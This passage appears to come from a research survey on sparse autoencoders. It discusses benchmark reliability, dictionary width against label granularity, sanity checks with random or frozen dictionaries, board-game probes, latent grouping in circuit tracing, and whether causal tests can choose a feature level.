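The removal scores are less trustworthy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the benchmark's measures by repeating them on the same SAE, following them through training, and applying them to artificial data with known features. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores on both removal tests fell as the SAEs trained, as though training made them worse. On the artificial data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs did better at removing spurious correlations than a dictionary built from the true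 features. Chanin advises against using either removal test.

The audit didn't cover absorption, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues had already found, using a different measure, that absorption rises with width. The evidence that wider dictionaries isolate concepts less well therefore comes mostly from absorption. Small differences between dictionaries also call for caution, because when Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

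Joh and Yu give a clearer example of two tasks that need different settings. They used the same SAEs to find latents with accurate labels and to sort documents by topic, using latents in place of words in a standard topic model. With 2,048 latents on newsgroup posts, raising the number of active latents per document from 8 to 32 cut the share of latents with accurate labels from 35.2 to 13.8 percent but raised agreement with the known topics from 0.56 to 0.66. For labelling, Joh and Yu recommend starting with 4 or 8 active latents and a moderately large dictionary. Sorting worked best with at least 128 active latents, and very wide dictionaries with few active latents were among the worst settings for that task.

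On the pragmatic view, some tasks may even be better done without a dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues on predicting labelled concepts when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the training data. In all four cases, an ordinary classifier trained directly on the activations did better on average than one trained on SAE latents.

### The level of the labels

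A task may favour a dictionary width simply because its labels match that level of detail. Suppose a coarse dictionary has one latent for physicians, and a fine one has separate latents for cardiologists, surgeons and general practitioners, who are equally common. If the label is "physician", the coarse latent has an F1 score of 1. Each fine latent activates only on physicians but misses two thirds of them, so it scores 0.5. If the label is "cardiologist", the cardiologist latent scores 1. The coarse latent activates on every cardiologist, but only a third of its activations are correct, so it scores 0.5.

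When a test allows only one latent per label, a dictionary that is finer than the label lowers the score by the same amount as one that is coarser. If the test allows several latents, the fine dictionary can combine its three latents and score 1 on "physician" too, while the coarse dictionary still can't pick out cardiologists. Tests that allow more latents therefore tend to favour finer dictionaries, whatever level the model uses.

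Models that play board games make this easier to examine, because the rules determine the state of the board after every move. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Karvonen and others trained SAEs on models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. One score, coverage, measured how well a single latent could identify each property of the board, such as which piece stands on a square. Another measured how well the researchers could reconstruct the board from all the latents that, when active, correctly indicated a property of the board at least 95 percent of the time.

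SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on these known properties than SAEs with 4,096, even though the usual unsupervised scores did not distinguish them. Those scores can therefore miss real differences in what a dictionary captures. But this doesn't show that 8,192 is closer to the model's own level, because comparing two widths can't establish where the improvement stops, and a wider dictionary has more latents from which to choose the best one for each property.

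The best chess SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage but 0.85 on reconstructing the board. One likely reason is that many latents were narrower than the listed properties, so several together could identify a property that no single latent could. SAEs trained on a chess model with random weights scored only 0.11 and 0.01, so the results depend on something the model had learned. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures, which shows that the information was present in the activations, but the SAEs had divided it differently from the researchers' list.

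The properties chosen for a test aren't necessarily the units the model uses. A chess model could represent a whole pawn structure as one unit, and a linear probe could still read off the position of each pawn. High scores show that a dictionary fits the chosen properties, but only further tests could show that the model computes with them separately.

Even tests that use known properties need controls. At an early layer where probes found little information about the board, the SAEs still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, so most of the apparent success had come from those pieces.

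### Dictionaries with random parts

A high score can show that a dictionary has found the model's units only if a dictionary that could not learn them would score much lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by restricting what SAEs could learn. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in some SAEs and froze the encoder weights at theirs in others. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

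On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a concept with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL. They explained 79 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent.

The near-equal scores for reconstruction and editing came from the soft-frozen version. With completely frozen directions, an SAE explained only 58 percent of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. A soft-frozen direction can move during training until it has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its start. Two unrelated directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so soft-frozen SAEs can learn a good deal about the model.

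The result is still a serious problem for anyone using such scores to choose a level. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs each move one latent as far as allowed towards the same feature, and the feature and the latents' two starting directions are all at right angles to each other. The two latents end up with a cosine similarity of 0.36, below the 0.7 that several studies require for a match. Both dictionaries might score well, although the two latents differ in direction from each other and from the feature.

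Similar controls give different results on different tests. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares SAEs by the effect of removing their latents. A trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1, but a soft-frozen one by only 1.19. Training had moved the unrestricted directions far from their starting points (median similarity 0.23), so most of that movement brought only a modest gain on this test. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a method for detecting fine-tuning. The method worked as well with random encoder directions as with a trained SAE, although the comparison used only one random dictionary. A researcher who only wanted to detect fine-tuning would have little reason to prefer one level of features to another.

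The best counter-evidence comes from the circuit in GPT-2 small that copies the correct name into a sentence. Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing a few latents could reproduce the effect of replacing a whole activation with one from a different sentence. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. This is good evidence that trained directions capture something useful about a known computation. It doesn't conflict much with Korznikov and colleagues' results, because completely frozen directions also did worse on their editing test.

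Passing the GPT-2 test doesn't show that a dictionary's features are at the right level. The trained SAEs in that study split the order of the two names among ten or more latents, and only about one of these is likely to be active on any given sentence. A researcher could therefore reverse the order by turning that latent off and another one on. If researchers can choose different latents for each sentence, the number of edits stays small however finely the SAE has split the attribute.

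Artificial data show more directly that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the right features, even with the correct width and sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE found 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true of language, the TopK SAE found only 43 percent, and the other three designs tested found 7 to 9 percent.

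Probing tests have a related weakness. On the artificial data in Chanin's audit, probes using 16 latents identified single features with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, but the average similarity between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An almost perfect probing score therefore can't distinguish between these SAEs, let alone show that one of them has the model's own level of granularity.

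### Grouping latents in circuit tracing

Researchers who want to explain a particular answer often avoid choosing a single level in advance. For their 2025 reports on circuit tracing, Anthropic researchers used very wide dictionaries, similar to those of SAEs, and drew a graph of the latents active on one prompt. Links in the graph show how strongly one latent affects another. Because the dictionaries are so wide, a single step in the model's reasoning often involves several latents with related meanings, which the researchers grouped by hand into one node.

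In one experiment, researchers prompted a model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Several of the active latents concerned Texas, and grouping them revealed a simple path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the activity of the Texas group with that of latents for another state, and the model named that state's capital instead.

Grouping makes dictionary width less important, because researchers can merge latents that are too narrow. When they do, they assume that the members of a group have the same function on the prompt in question. Suppose two Texas latents change the activity of a later latent for "Austin" by +3 and −2. A graph that shows only their combined effect of +1 hides that they push the later latent in opposite directions.

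It also assumes that each latent belongs in one group. This is reasonable when a broad concept has split into narrower ones, but not in cases of composition or absorption. A "blue square" latent would belong partly with "blue" and partly with "square". If a latent for Dallas has absorbed the direction for Texas, the general Texas latent may not activate on this prompt. The Dallas latent would then represent both Dallas and Texas, and a researcher could not separate the two steps by sorting whole latents into groups.

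Swapping the entire Texas group shows that the group matters, but not that its members are interchangeable. A researcher could test whether they are by turning one member down and another up so that their total effect on the "Austin" latent stays the same. If the group is a single unit for this computation, the other later latents and the final answer should hardly change. It would also help to have several people group the same latents independently and to test their groups on new prompts.

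Latents that are interchangeable on one prompt may not be on another. For example, latents for Texas geography and Texas courts might be interchangeable when the model names the state capital, but probably not when it answers a question about a lawsuit. Grouping them would then be correct only for some questions, much as a single variable for base64 is correct only for some predictions.

### Units defined by their effect on the output

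Circuit tracing starts with units that a dictionary has learned, then groups them by what they do. Another approach is to define the units themselves by their effect on the model's output. This could reduce unnecessary splitting, which occurs partly because the usual SAE loss gives equal weight to all variation in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues. A dictionary trained for reconstruction used 593 latents for a direction that had almost no effect on the model except at the first token, while a dictionary trained on the model's output used only 2.

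The earlier example of algebra and geometry shows how this can change the preferred level. The activation vectors were $(4, 3)$ for geometry and $(4, -3)$ for algebra, and each unit of activation cost 0.2. Suppose that later layers use only the first neuron, and count errors on the second neuron with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The loss for each text is then

$$L_{\text{mathematics}} = 9w + 0.8, \qquad L_{\text{separate}} = 1.0$$

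With $w = 1$, which is the ordinary reconstruction loss, the dictionary with separate latents for algebra and geometry is much better. With $w = 0$, the single mathematics latent is better, because the difference between the topics no longer counts.

If later layers use the second neuron even slightly, however, $w$ should be above zero. The separate latents have the lower loss once $w$ exceeds about 0.022. A dictionary whose two latents tilt only slightly towards geometry and algebra can have a lower loss than the single latent at even smaller values. When the output is used to define units, representing variation that has no effect on it doesn't lower the loss, but someone still has to decide how small an effect to ignore.

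A component defined by its effect on the output could be a very small part of a concept's representation. Suppose it holds 5 percent of the concept's variance. Swapping it for another concept's component usually changes the model's answer, while swapping the remainder rarely does.

An SAE could then leave out the component entirely and still explain 95 percent of the concept's variance. The fully trained SAE that explained 85 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B left 15 percent unexplained, three times as much, so it could be missing a component like this.

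The remainder could still matter for outputs that the swaps did not test, or for distinguishing cases that the swaps treated as the same. If so, defining units by a wider range of outputs would probably give finer units.

### Whether causal tests select a level

Causal tests are better at ruling out units that are too coarse than units that are too fine. If a single "base64" unit passes, separate units for letters and digits pass too. To choose the single unit, we have to add a preference for simpler descriptions, which isn't part of the causal test.

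Counting the latents that affect the output doesn't establish the right granularity, because the count can depend heavily on the dictionary. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts latents whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. A trained SAE had 328. Replacing its decoder with random directions reduced the number to 225, but replacing its encoder with random directions raised it to 3,040, because nearly every latent was then active. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, the paper's SAEs recovered none of them at any of eight widths, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 was enough for a match.

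A successful swap also does not show whether the swapped part is one unit. The small component in the example above might be indivisible or might contain several smaller units that the swap moves together. Researchers could find out by dividing it and swapping each part separately, much as Leask and colleagues did with the latents for Tokyo and Paris.
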